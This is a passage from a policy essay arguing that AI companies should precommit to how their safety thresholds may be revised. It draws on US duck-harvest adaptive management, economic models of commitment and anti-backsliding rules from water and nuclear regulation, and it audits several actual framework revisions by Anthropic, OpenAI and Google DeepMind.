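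The declaration also doesn't show that the revisions were harmless. The 2025 rule would have required Anthropic to treat the threshold as passed once the company could no longer rule that out. According to its private Risk Report, that point had come by August, if the doubling is measured in the same way. Changing the burden of proof therefore probably delayed the declaration by at least three months, while the company estimated that its pace was close to double.

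Outsiders could do little to check the forecast. The redactions to METR's assessment covered predictions about future models, and Zinner notes that Anthropic did not specify in the filing which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner also found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, and an announcement of delays followed on 30 November.

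Meanwhile, METR staff reported on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also "getting harder to measure". If that continues, more results will leave it unclear whether a threshold has been reached, and companies will need to have decided in advance what to do about them.

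## How duck hunting rules in the United States learn from evidence

American officials also work from uncertain measurements when they set the duck hunting season, but they decide in advance which season each result will lead to. Every year the US Fish and Wildlife Service uses the latest duck count to look up the season in a table, and later uses the next count to improve the models behind the table. This programme, called adaptive harvest management, began in 1995. Since then, neither the Service nor the councils of state agencies that advise it have recommended departing from the prescribed general duck season, according to the Service's *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* (2026).

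According to *Protocol and practice in the adaptive management of waterfowl harvests* (1999), the older system had no well-defined objectives, did not account for uncertain outcomes, and made poor use of hunting rules as a way to learn. That system also caused a lot of argument. *Multilevel learning in the adaptive management of waterfowl harvests*, a review of the first twenty years, credits the programme with making the yearly decisions less contentious.

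### A goal, a menu and four models

The programme relies mainly on mallards, which make up a large part of the American duck harvest and have traditionally been a good guide to how other species are doing. The mallards that breed in the middle of the continent determine the season in the Mississippi and Central flyways, two of the four regions the Service uses to manage migratory birds.

The goal is to maximise the total number of these mallards that hunters can take over the long term. This goal also protects the ducks, because hunting can continue only if the population survives.

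The Service can close the season or choose one of three packages of rules. In the Mississippi Flyway, the restrictive package allows 30 days of hunting and three ducks a day, the moderate one 45 days and six ducks, and the liberal one 60 days and six ducks. The Service modelled the first packages on rules it had used between 1979 and 1993, so it already had some idea of their effects. Having only a few options also makes learning easier, because if the rules were different every year, nobody could gather enough data on any of them.

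For most of the programme's history, the Service compared four models of how mallards respond to hunting. They combined the possible answers to two questions, which *Conditions and limitations on learning in the adaptive management of mallard harvests* (2002) sets out:

- Do hunting deaths come on top of natural deaths? If they do, hunting is "additive". If many of the ducks that hunters shoot would have died that year anyway, it is "compensatory", and a longer season does less harm.
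- How much does crowding reduce breeding? If the effect is strong, the ducks that survive the hunting season raise many more young when there are fewer of them, so the population can withstand more hunting. If it is weak, the population recovers more slowly.

Biologists had argued about the first question for decades. The programme let them set hunting seasons without resolving it, by weighting each model by how well it had predicted the number of ducks so far.

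### From the survey to the season

Each spring, crews count breeding mallards from the air, along with the prairie ponds where many of them raise their young. Some hunters also report the numbered bands on ducks they shoot. After correcting for unreported bands, the Service can estimate what share of the population hunters killed.

A computer then works out which package would give the largest expected long-term harvest for every combination of mallard and pond numbers. The calculation has to cover many years because a duck that hunters shoot this year can't breed next year. The table below, from the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024), shows part of the result for the 2025 season if the previous season was liberal.

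| Mallards, in millions | 3 million ponds | 4 million ponds | 5 million ponds | 6 million ponds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | Closed | Closed | Closed | Restrictive |
| 4.5 | Closed | Restrictive | Restrictive | Restrictive |
| 5.0 | Restrictive | Restrictive | Moderate | Liberal |
| 5.5 | Restrictive | Moderate | Liberal | Liberal |
| 6.0 | Liberal | Liberal | Liberal | Liberal |

The 2024 survey found 6.61 million mallards and 5.16 million ponds, which meant a liberal season for 2025. Anyone with the full table can check this by looking up the two numbers.

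The survey has a margin of error, but the table assigns a season to every result, including those near a boundary, so officials don't have to decide whether an estimate of 5.2 million mallards really means there are more than 5 million. The computer allows for errors in the predictions when it fills in the table.

The Service has to choose the season well in advance. It used to wait for the spring survey, but it now chooses each season in the autumn of the year before, using that year's spring count. Its simulations suggested that using the older count would make little difference to the long-term results.

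### One year's update

After choosing a season, the Service records how many ducks each model predicts for the following spring. When the new count arrives, it updates the weights with Bayes' rule. If model *i* has the weight *wᵢ* and gave the probability *pᵢ* to the count that the survey found, then

new weight of model *i* = *wᵢpᵢ* / (*w₁p₁* + *w₂p₂* + *w₃p₃* + *w₄p₄*).

Suppose that all four models start with equal weights, and the survey finds about 7 million mallards. The probabilities here are invented.

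| Model | Old weight | Probability it gave to the count | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, weak crowding effect | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.100 | 0.40 |
| Additive, strong crowding effect | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.20 |
| Compensatory, weak crowding effect | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.30 |
| Compensatory, strong crowding effect | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.10 |

The products add up to 0.25, and dividing each one by 0.25 gives the new weights. The combined weight of the two additive models rises from 0.50 to 0.60.

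The new weights can change the season even if the number of ducks stays the same. Suppose the computer has estimated the long-term harvest, in arbitrary units, from choosing each package this year.

| Model | Moderate season | Liberal season |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, weak crowding effect | 7 | 4 |
| Additive, strong crowding effect | 8 | 9 |
| Compensatory, weak crowding effect | 8 | 9 |
| Compensatory, strong crowding effect | 9 | 12 |
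| Average with the old weights | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| Average with the new weights | 7.7 | 7.3 |

The new weights change the season with the higher expected value from liberal to moderate. A liberal season is still better under three of the four models, and the fourth has a weight of only 0.40. The moderate season has the higher expected value because a liberal season would do a lot of damage if the fourth model were right.

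A serious limitation of the formula is that it only compares the models it is given. If all four share an error, it will still rate one of them as the best. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2002) reports that the Service had to correct the models themselves in 2002, after finding that it had been overestimating mallard population growth by 11 percent.

### What the Service has learned since 1995

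The models began with equal weights. By 2003, the two with a weak crowding effect had a combined weight of 91 percent, and the two with additive hunting deaths had 58 percent, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2003). Eight years of surveys had therefore moved the odds on crowding from even to about ten to one, but had moved the odds on hunting deaths, the older and more important question, only to about 1.4 to one. The weights were the same two years later, and the Service's *AHM Report 2005* (2005) still described the evidence about hunting deaths as equivocal.

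The weights for 2007 also favoured additive deaths and a weak crowding effect. *Learning and adaptation in the management of waterfowl harvests* (2011) notes that this had made the table more cautious than in the programme's early years. The seasons didn't change, though, because there were enough mallards for a liberal season even under the more cautious table. In 2001 the survey found 8.7 million mallards. From 1992 to 2024 the population never fell below 6.2 million, and in the table for 2025 even 6 million is enough for a liberal season.

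This long run of liberal seasons has limited what the Service can learn. Its data on how many mallards hunters killed from 1998 to 2023 all come from liberal seasons. It expects hunters to kill 11.1 percent of adult males in a liberal season and 9.4 percent in a moderate one, but the second figure rests partly on judgement. Its standard deviation is 2.1 percentage points, which is larger than the 1.7-point difference between the two rates, so the Service can't be sure that a moderate season would save many ducks.

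The Service could have learned faster by choosing a moderate season in some years as an experiment, as an active manager would. Instead, it learns passively from whichever season the table prescribes.

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service has still corrected some of its predictions. In 2002 it let moderate and liberal seasons start about a week earlier and end about a week later. An analysis had suggested that this would add about 2 percentage points to the share of mallards killed. After two decades of data, the Service put the increase at 0.4 points, with a standard deviation of 0.6, so there may have been no effect. It warned that a reliable answer would require a controlled experiment.

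In 2020, the Service approved a replacement for the old mallard models. Its 2024 report uses a single model, which estimates how much hunting adds to other deaths instead of choosing between two extremes. The Service still updates with Bayesian methods, but now applies them to a range of possible values.

Murphey (2026) reports in *Waterfowl Season Outlook* that the number of mallards fell by 11 percent between 2025 and 2026, to the lowest level since 1993, but that the Service would probably recommend liberal seasons again for 2027–28. HuntingLife gives the 2026 count as 5.9 million, though for a slightly different area from the one the table covers. Drieslein (2026), in *Outdoor Insights*, quotes a comment that a moderate season was only "a couple of steps away".

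Some hunters blame the liberal seasons for the decline. The scientists in Murphey's account, from the conservation group Ducks Unlimited and elsewhere, blame drought and habitat loss, and they have good evidence that ponds matter. But nobody has seen how today's mallards would do under a stricter season. In 2024 the Service calculated that the population would average 7.79 million if its model was right and the Service kept following the table. In a drought, the population can be expected to stay below that average for a few years. If it doesn't recover once the ponds do, the Service will need to re-examine its model.

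### Quick updates and slow revisions

Every year the Service puts new numbers into the table and accepts the result. It revises the table's goal or its menu of regulatory options through a separate process with its own schedule, and an unpopular season is not a reason to start that process early.

Under the August 2026 rule, the Service can revise the menu of general duck seasons at most once every five years. Either the Service or the state councils must announce the review at a public meeting at least a year before any change takes effect. The Service must then publish a proposal and take comments. The last change took effect with the 2021–22 season.

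The Service has a good reason to change the menu of packages rarely. Its calculations run about a hundred years ahead and rely on the assumption that the share of ducks hunters take under each package will stay roughly the same. If the rules for a "moderate" season changed every year, that assumption would fail, and data from old moderate seasons would be of little use in predicting the next one.

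Replacing a model is quicker. The new mallard model needed support from the state councils and a public notice, but the Service didn't have to reconsider the menu. That seems sensible, since a better model changes the predictions without changing the goal.

The rules also make it easier for the Service to set a stricter season than a more lenient one. If something unexpected threatens a species, the Service can choose a stricter season than the table prescribes and explain why. It did so for the northern pintail in 2002 and 2003, when numbers were at a record low, and then revised the pintail rules in 2004. To set a more lenient season than the table prescribes, it must first change the rules through the full public process, so an official under pressure from hunters can't make a one-year exception for them.

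### Disputes and slow progress

Most of the politics ends up in the slower process. In 2003 the state councils asked the Service never to close the season while there were at least 5.5 million mallards, and it agreed, because its models suggested that closures above that level were unnecessary. Five years later the Service stopped counting Alaska's mallards as part of this population, so it had to lower the limit to match. Subtracting the Alaskan birds gave 5.25 million. But simulations showed that closures would then become 70 percent more frequent, so the Service looked for another method and settled on 4.75 million.

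This looks a lot like drift, because the Service looked for a new number after the first proved inconvenient, and the new one allowed more hunting. But the Service also had a test that the new number could fail: the rule should perform as it had before the change in counting. In simulations, 4.75 million passed. The Service published the numbers and its reasoning, so outsiders could dispute them. Anthropic gave outsiders no such test when it reworded its threshold to match its "underlying intent".

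Congress can also change the available packages without waiting for evidence. Because of a 2019 law, the Service let hunting seasons run until 31 January under every package, even the restrictive one.

Some improvements have been slow. The Service decided in 2013 that it preferred to fix the menu for five years at a time, but didn't put this into its regulations until 2026. It still can't calculate the best seasons for all the main duck populations together, because the computation is too hard. *Learning and adaptation in waterfowl conservation* (2016) calls institutional and cultural changes in this field "slow, messy processes", since many people must first agree that change is necessary. The 2011 paper raised a similar concern, that the programme might learn about ducks faster than it could change itself.

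The 2026 rule, which was also disputed, replaced yearly federal rulemaking with a memorandum that the Service issues every three years, or sooner if the table prescribes a different season. Apart from two people who opposed hunting itself, all the commenters objected to the three-year cycle, partly because the Service had not coordinated it with the state councils. The Service kept the cycle but promised to continue choosing the season every year.

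The whole system's dependence on the survey is a more serious problem. The pandemic stopped the survey in 2020 and 2021, and the Service filled the gap with estimates from its models. That works for a year or two, but the Service can't improve its models using their own predictions. The programme's scientists have warned that recent shocks, including budget problems, have made the system less resilient, and they are studying what would happen if monitoring shrank.

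### Is it too easy a case?

Duck hunting suits this method unusually well. Some of the surveys go back to 1955, new results come in every year, and if the Service allows too much hunting one year, it can usually allow less the next.

The stakes are also fairly low. Hunting migratory birds supports about $2.7 billion of economic activity a year, but the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service has found that small changes in season length and bag limits don't affect how many people hunt. Hunters also largely share the programme's goal, because they need ducks. An AI company, by contrast, can profit from a release while other people bear most of the risk.

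The strongest reason for doubt is that following the table has never required much sacrifice. Hunters give up nothing as long as it keeps prescribing liberal seasons, and nobody knows whether officials would accept a run of short seasons as calmly. The best evidence that they would comes from another species, a diving duck called scaup, for which the method prescribed restrictive limits in both 2024 and 2025. Those limits are easier to accept, though, because hunters can still shoot other ducks.

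The programme's success probably also comes partly from how its rules are written, which is easier to copy than good data or low stakes. The agencies at Glen Canyon had careful measurements and a fairly cheap experiment too, but their trigger only started a discussion, whereas the duck table specifies the decision.

### What an AI developer could copy

A developer could start with the table. It would write down three or four packages of safeguards, from its ordinary protections to a halt, and assign one to every combination of test results, including unclear ones. It would therefore have to decide how to handle unclear results before it had a model waiting for release. Making the table requires no data about disasters, but the developer would have to defend its choice of boundaries.

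It could also separate the two speeds. Staff would apply the table to each new model and could always choose a stricter package, but a more lenient one would have to wait for a scheduled review. If changes required a year's notice, for instance, Anthropic could not have changed its definition of accelerated research a week before the cutoff for an assessment.

The weights are useful where results arrive often. Suppose some of a company's researchers think AI has sped up their work by a fifth, and others think it has doubled their speed. Before each new model finishes training, both groups could write down how likely they think various test scores are. After a few models, the weights would show whose forecasts deserve more trust. The company could use the same method to compare rival estimates of how quickly outsiders will break a new filter.

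The method works much less well for catastrophes, because a year without a biological attack barely changes the weights. A company also has little idea how many attacks a given safeguard would prevent, whereas the Service can roughly estimate how many ducks hunters will kill under each package.

A company also has no single goal like the long-term harvest. To calculate the best package, it would have to decide how many months of delay a given reduction in pandemic risk is worth. Any figure would be controversial, and a company that chooses the figure alone can choose one that favours release.

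Finally, mallards changed little between 1995 and 2024, so the Service can combine each year's count with earlier ones. An AI company can't do that for long, because its models and tests change too quickly. Even with decades of comparable data, the Service learned slowly about duck deaths from hunting, so a company should not expect to settle its hardest questions by accumulating data.

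## Deciding in advance how a threshold may change

A company that copied the duck table would still have to decide how to revise it. Today, an AI company can usually rewrite a threshold the same week its model reaches it. A sensible company may want to give up some of that freedom, even though it will know more later than it does now.

### Promises that become unattractive

Economists call a promise "time-inconsistent" if it is best when made but unattractive when the time comes to keep it. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the example of a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. Suppose the government says it will not build levees there. Once there are houses, protecting them is the better choice. Builders know this, so they build the houses, and the government pays for the levees.

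By the time the officials decide about the levees, the houses already exist, so they have no reason to consider how the prospect of levees encouraged people to build. This happens even though the officials aren't shortsighted and may want exactly what the public wants. A law against building on the flood plain would have avoided the problem.

The product division of an AI company can be in the same position as the builders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the division can spend $20 million this year on the safeguards next year's model will need. If the safeguards aren't ready, waiting for them will cost the division $100 million in sales. If the company loosens its threshold instead, lawsuits and lost trust will cost the company an expected $50 million, none of which comes out of the division's budget.

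A division will spend $20 million to avoid losing $100 million if it expects the threshold to hold, but it will spend nothing if it expects the company to loosen the threshold. When the model is ready and the safeguards aren't, the company's leaders will loosen the threshold, because by then doing so means losing $50 million instead of $100 million. The company would have spent only $20 million if everyone had known that it couldn't loosen the threshold just because the safeguards were late.

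Competition makes this worse. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that rivals can undercut a company that spends on safety, which puts companies under steady pressure to weaken their voluntary commitments. So a company can predict the direction of its future bias without knowing what it will learn.

### A floor with freedom above it

A company could remove the temptation by fixing every rule permanently, but then it couldn't use what it learned. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies this trade-off for a person deciding how much to save. The person will later be tempted to spend too much, and will also learn how urgently they need money, which nobody else can observe.

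If *c* is spending now and *k* is saving, the person's earlier self wants to maximise *θU*(*c*) + *W*(*k*). Here *U* and *W* are the benefits of spending and saving, and *θ* is how urgent spending turns out to be. The later self maximises *θU*(*c*) + *βW*(*k*), where *β* is less than 1. A lower *β* means a stronger temptation to spend.

Amador and colleagues found that the best rule always includes a minimum level of saving. If the probabilities of the different values of *θ* meet a certain condition, the best rule is that minimum alone, and the person can save any amount above it.

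For example, suppose a person has $90,000, *U* and *W* are logarithms, *θ* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, and *β* is 0.8. The minimum should start to bind at the value of *θ* for which *θ*/*β* equals the average of all values of *θ* from there up. That value is 1, because 1/0.8 and the average of the values from 1 to 1.5 are both 1.25. A tempted person with a *θ* of 1 saves $40,000, so that is the best minimum.

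| Urgency of spending (*θ*) | Saving the earlier self would want | Saving without a minimum | Saving with the best minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $60,000 | $55,000 | $55,000 |
| 0.75 | $51,000 | $46,000 | $46,000 |
| 1.0 | $45,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 1.25 | $40,000 | $35,000 | $40,000 |
| 1.5 | $36,000 | $31,000 | $40,000 |

The earlier self would never want to save less than $36,000, however urgent the need. But the best minimum is higher, because a person allowed to save only $36,000 would do so too readily. They would already save that little at a *θ* of 1.2, when the earlier self would want to save about $41,000. But with the higher minimum, a person with a very urgent need saves $4,000 too much. If *β* falls to 0.6, the best minimum rises to about $43,000, so a person who expects more temptation should accept a stricter rule.

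For an AI company, saving corresponds to safeguards and spending to releasing models sooner. The company knows things about its models that outsiders don't, and it is predictably biased towards releasing them. The savings model therefore supports a minimum level of protection that the company can't lower on its own judgement but can exceed. Anthropic has one promise of this kind, for the less advanced of its two weapons thresholds. It says that the details of its safeguards may change but that it will maintain "equally or more robust measures".

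A company's published minimum for precautions shouldn't rise every time the company exceeds it. If every extra precaution became permanent, a company would hesitate to take one, for example when a test result was worrying but might be wrong. It should be free to add precautions and later return to its published minimum, and face restrictions only when it wants to go below that.

### Where the savings model doesn't fit

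The model assumes a limit to how urgent spending can become. Amador and colleagues show that without one, the best rule can be to have no minimum. Nobody knows the limits of what might happen in AI or how likely each possibility is. Depending on how the probabilities are distributed, the best rule may be more complicated than a minimum.

The model also assumes that the earlier self's wishes are the right ones. But a company may have given too little weight to public safety even when it wrote its first commitment. Amador and colleagues apply the same mathematics to people who ignore the effects of their choices on others, with a planner setting the minimum on everyone's behalf. That version fits AI better, but it implies that someone other than the company should have a say in the minimum.

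The minimum also has to stay in force. A company that restricts its own revisions can usually revise those restrictions too, unlike a saver who puts money into an account that stays locked until retirement.

A more encouraging difference is that outsiders can check some of what a company knows. If they could verify how urgently the saver needed money, the rule could depend directly on that need and there would be no trade-off. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) considers cases where checking is possible but expensive. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule is a limit with an escape clause. The decision-maker can act freely within the limit and, if it is too restrictive, can ask for an audit, which then determines the right action. Auditing every decision is never best, however cheap the audits are.

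Governments use such clauses in their budget rules. Until 2010, Germany could exceed its deficit limit if there was a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", a phrase that could mean many things. The clause now covers natural disasters and unusual emergencies outside the government's control. Parliament must approve both the exception and a plan to pay down the extra debt.

Halac and Yared assume that the audit reveals the truth, though. Tests of AI models often leave room for disagreement, so a company's escape clause has to specify what happens when the auditor is unsure. The obvious default is to keep the old threshold.

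Facts about AI also tend to persist. If a model can help a novice this year, next year's model probably can too. The 2006 model does not cover this kind of persistence, but Halac and Yared study governments with persistent circumstances in separate work on fiscal rules. If a company wrongly loosens a threshold, the error is likely to affect several models in a row because the facts persist.

### How small steps add up

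An escape clause for large changes won't stop a company from making many small ones. Suppose the company that strengthens its safeguards when volunteers complete 40 percent of a laboratory procedure raises that threshold seven times, by a tenth each time. Each change looks modest next to the previous version, but together they almost double the threshold, to about 78 percent.

| Revision | Threshold (percent of steps) | Change from the previous version | Change from the original |
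|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.0 | | |
| 1 | 44.0 | +10% | +10% |
| 2 | 48.4 | +10% | +21% |
| 3 | 53.2 | +10% | +33% |
| 4 | 58.6 | +10% | +46% |
| 5 | 64.4 | +10% | +61% |
| 6 | 70.9 | +10% | +77% |
| 7 | 77.9 | +10% | +95% |

The remedy is to compare each new version with the original as well as with the previous one. If the company needed a full review to raise the threshold more than 25 percent above the original, the third revision would require one. The original has to stay fixed, because if each review set a new starting point, three increases of 25 percent would also multiply the threshold by 1.95.

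Most commitments contain few numbers to compare. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared twelve companies' policies and gave eight of them 10 percent or less for quantitative thresholds. A company can weaken a commitment without numbers by replacing "will" with "may", covering fewer models or moving a decision to a less independent committee.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) provides a useful checklist for finding such changes. It treats a change as material if it affects a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company must disclose, or what happens when the condition is met. It proposes that companies list every material change and its direction. Without that list, an auditor who reads only the current text would treat every earlier weakening as part of the baseline.

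### Five questions for any revision

A list of changes shows whether a commitment has become looser, but not whether it should have. The following questions help separate justified revision from drift.

1. **What new evidence supports the change?** It should concern the risk or the safeguards, rather than the cost of waiting.
2. **Did the evidence exist before a model neared the threshold?** Evidence that arrives later can be perfectly good, but the company has had more reason to look for it, and more chances to choose a favourable interpretation.
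3. **Could the same study have led the company to tighten the threshold?** If no result would have done so, the study wasn't much of a test. The company also has to publish every study it runs. Suppose a small study has a 20 percent chance of wrongly favouring a looser threshold. If the company runs four independent studies, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent.
4. **Who gains, and who bears the risk if the change is wrong?** A company that benefits from a revision may still be right. But if it gains the sales while others bear the risk, somebody who doesn't share in the sales should check the evidence.
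5. **What replaces the protection that the company is removing?** If the evidence shows that the protection was unnecessary, nothing has to. Otherwise the company should show that the replacement works about as well.

The fifth question has a long history in nuclear power. *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains how reactor operators can justify changes to their licence conditions. An operator can make up for weakening one defence by adding another, but the guide warns against relying too heavily on programmes such as inspection and training in place of safety equipment. It also says that a risk calculation can't be the only evidence that the remaining defences are adequately balanced, because such calculations leave out unforeseen failures.

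An AI company could apply the same standard if it wanted to replace a filter that automatically blocks dangerous answers with staff who review conversations afterwards. The staff might catch many of the same users, but only after the model had answered. Even a calculation showing equal risk would probably miss some of the ways the review could fail.

### Rules for revising and what they cost

A company under pressure may answer all five questions too generously. It can therefore also restrict when and how it makes a revision.

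| Rule | What it helps prevent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | A change made in the rush before a launch | Good corrections have to wait too |
| No change for a model under assessment | Fitting the threshold to a result the company has seen | A mistaken threshold applies to at least one more model |
| Expiry date | A temporary exception that becomes permanent | Staff have to make the case again |
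| Cumulative cap | Small steps that add up | A large justified change takes longer |
| Supermajority | A narrow majority that gives in to pressure | A minority can block a good change |

Notice should come before the change. According to Zhu, California gives large developers thirty days to publish a materially changed framework and a justification for it. The European Union's code of practice gives signatories five business days to send each update to the EU's AI Office, with an account of how and why the framework changed. These duties help outsiders find out about a change, but not in time to object before it takes effect.

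A ban on changes during an assessment can easily become a ban on all changes, because a large company may always have some model under assessment. The company can avoid this by applying each revision only to models that it starts assessing later. It also needs a notice period, or it could finish a hurried revision the day before an assessment began.

Expiry dates should apply to loosenings, not to protections. When a loosening expires, the stricter threshold returns. If the threshold expired, the company could remove it by doing nothing.

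The effect of a supermajority depends on how independently people vote. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of seven directors has a 40 percent chance of supporting a bad loosening and an 80 percent chance of supporting a good one. If four votes are enough, a bad loosening passes 29 percent of the time and a good one 97 percent. If five are needed, those chances fall to 10 percent and 85 percent. That looks like a good trade if each director judges separately. If they all rely on the same presentation by the same executives, a fifth vote adds much less protection.

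GovAI describes a different approach in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. If a decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, it needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Requiring approval from a second body with different incentives may help more than requiring extra votes from the board.

These restrictions shouldn't apply to every edit. Nuclear reactor operators can make many changes without the regulator's prior approval, as long as the changes don't erode the basis on which it granted the licence. NRC (1997) reported that over more than thirty years this rule had given operators flexibility and, where they applied it properly, preserved safety. An AI company could likewise correct a typo or replace a broken test computer immediately, and use the slower process only for changes that materially weaken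 a commitment.

### A working clause from water permits

American water law already restricts loosening in this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *NPDES Permit Writers' Manual* (2010), a guide for officials who write pollution permits, explains the "anti-backsliding" rules, under which a new permit generally can't set a looser limit than the old one. One of the exceptions covers new information that would have justified a looser limit at the start, but a revised regulation doesn't count as new information. Even when an exception applies, the new limit can't allow a violation of water quality standards.

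In one of the manual's examples, a factory may discharge water containing up to 60 milligrams of suspended solids per litre, but it discharges 100 and asks for its limit to be raised to that level. The river already contains too much of this pollution, but new modelling shows that it would meet the standard if the factory's limit were 75. The official should refuse 100 but may allow 75, the highest limit the evidence supports.

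An AI company could write a similar clause for the laboratory threshold of 40 percent. The numbers below are only illustrative.

> 1. The company may lower this threshold at any time, and may later return to the published level.
> 2. The company may raise the published level only if evidence obtained since it set that level shows that the risk is lower than it believed, or that another protection reduces the risk as much. The company must publish the plan of any study before seeing the results, and then publish all the results.
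> 3. An increase takes effect 90 days after the company publishes it, and does not apply to any model the company has already begun to assess.
> 4. An increase to more than 25 percent above the original threshold also requires a full outside review and the votes of five of the seven directors.
> 5. An increase expires after one year unless the company renews it under these rules.
> 6. Whatever the threshold, the stronger safeguards apply if any volunteer completes the whole procedure with the model's help.

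**A request to grant.** In January, the company publishes a plan for a large trial at an independent laboratory. The company says it will lower the threshold if anyone who completes less than 40 percent of the steps produces something that works, and consider raising it if nobody below 50 percent does. In April, the laboratory reports that nobody below 55 percent produced something that worked. On 1 May, the company publishes the results and asks to raise the threshold to 48 percent. It will not begin to assess its next model until September.

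The company can raise the threshold from 40 to 48. The evidence is new and could have led to a stricter threshold. The 20 percent increase is below the cap, and the new threshold is still 7 points below the lowest success. The 90 days end before September. The company gains from the change, but an independent laboratory produced the evidence. The company doesn't have to replace the lost protection, because the trial suggests that it wasn't needed between 40 and 48.

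**A request to refuse.** In October, volunteers using the new model complete 50 percent of the steps. The company asks to raise the threshold from 48 percent to 52 percent so it can release the model without stronger safeguards. It points out that nobody below 55 percent succeeded in the April trial and a competitor has just released a similar model.

This increase is only about 8 percent, much smaller than the one in May, but it fails for several reasons. The company already had the April results when it chose 48, and it chose that number to keep a margin. The competitor's release doesn't show how much help this model gives. The company has also begun to assess the model. A threshold of 52 would also be 30 percent above the original, so the increase would need a full review.

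The company may be right that 52 is safe, in which case the clause delays the release needlessly. The company can still release the model once the stronger safeguards are ready. Meanwhile, it can plan a new trial that might justify a higher threshold for later models.

### Early mistakes

One objection to such rules is that they lock in early mistakes. Companies wrote their first thresholds when they knew little, and some will be too strict. If thresholds are hard to loosen, one based on a poor guess in 2023 could still apply to models years later.

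A rule with no exceptions would do that, and even the water rules come close in places. In another of the manual's examples, new models show that a river would stay clean enough if a sewage plant had a looser limit. The exception for new information isn't enough, because for this type of limit it applies only if total pollution falls. The plant may still get the looser limit under a separate provision for rivers that already meet the standard, but letting good evidence justify the change directly would have been simpler.

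The draft clause lets good evidence correct a threshold that is too strict, but the correction takes time. In the January request, the company waited about seven months after publishing its plan before using the new threshold. A company that releases models often could have several releases affected by a delay that long. It can reduce the effect of the delay by testing its thresholds well before a model gets near them. The company can correct a threshold that is too lax, which is a more dangerous mistake, the same day.

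A harder problem is that a company may choose a lax threshold at the start if it knows the rules will make loosening it later difficult, much as the builders chose where to build by predicting what the government would do. A company could reduce this incentive by calling its first threshold provisional and scheduling one full review, on a fixed date, before it expects any model to come close to the threshold. At that review it could move the threshold in either direction without counting the change towards the cap. If a model came close before the review, the provisional threshold would apply to it and the company would have to postpone the review.

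## Testing the revisions AI companies have made

Anthropic has published nine versions of its scaling commitment, Google DeepMind four and OpenAI two. The table below applies the five questions about justified revision and drift to nine of the changes between those versions. A verdict of drift is based on what the company published and doesn't mean that anyone acted in bad faith or that the change was dangerous.

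| Company and date | Change | Reason given | Evidence cited | Direction | Was a model near the threshold? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three | Frequent deadlines led to rushed tests | One round that improved by running three days late | Looser | No, according to Anthropic | Partly justified, but six months is longer than the evidence supports |
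| Anthropic, October 2024 | A written case that a model is below the threshold, instead of preset tests | Preset tests go out of date | Its own experience of replacing one | Mixed | No, according to Anthropic | Probably justified at the time |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests early | Thresholds don't fall into neat levels | None | Looser | Probably | Probably drift, partly offset by a new threshold |
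| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security standard leaves out more kinds of insiders | Theft by staff adds little risk | An argument, but no data | Looser | Yes | Probably drift, though the argument may be right |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | New wording for novel weapons | It fits the threat better | None | Mixed | Possibly | Unclear |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No more tracking of persuasion | It doesn't fit the definition of severe harm | An argument, but no data | Looser | Unclear | Probably drift, with low confidence |
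| OpenAI, April 2025 | New rule for releasing high-risk models | Clearer requirements | None | Mixed | Unclear | Unclear, and perhaps a small change in practice |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | New threshold for harmful manipulation | Models may become able to manipulate people on a large scale | Early research | Tighter | Unclear | Not drift |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Earlier thresholds and stronger security | To deal with risks before they become severe | None | Tighter | Unclear | Not drift |

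### Three days late

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four ways it had fallen short. For example, it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month limit. The extra days had improved the tests by letting staff elicit more of the model's capabilities. Anthropic responded by extending the limit to six months.

The old limit was flawed because frequent deadlines left less time for thorough tests. Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, so running such tests more often would have achieved little.

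The evidence for extending the limit between tests from three months to six was that one round had improved with three extra days, and a two-week grace period would have dealt with that. The longer limit also lets a model change more between tests. If improvements made after training bring a threefold gain a year, as Anthropic guesses, they amount to a factor of about 1.3 after three months and 1.7 after six. A second rule limited this effect by requiring Anthropic to test again whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. At the average pace of 2018 to 2024, about 35-fold a year, that takes a little under five months, so the interval would have grown from three months to almost five, rather than to six.

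Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of its compliance. It could also have concluded that it needed to start its tests earlier.

### From preset tests to written cases

Anthropic's first policy relied on tests it specified beforehand. In the October 2024 revision, it replaced them with a written case that each model was far enough below every threshold. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it did so because preset tests can miss new risks or be stricter than the threshold requires, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one in advance. Anthropic had already run into this problem when it replaced a placeholder test of autonomy with one it considered better, although on one reading of the old policy it should have revised the policy first.

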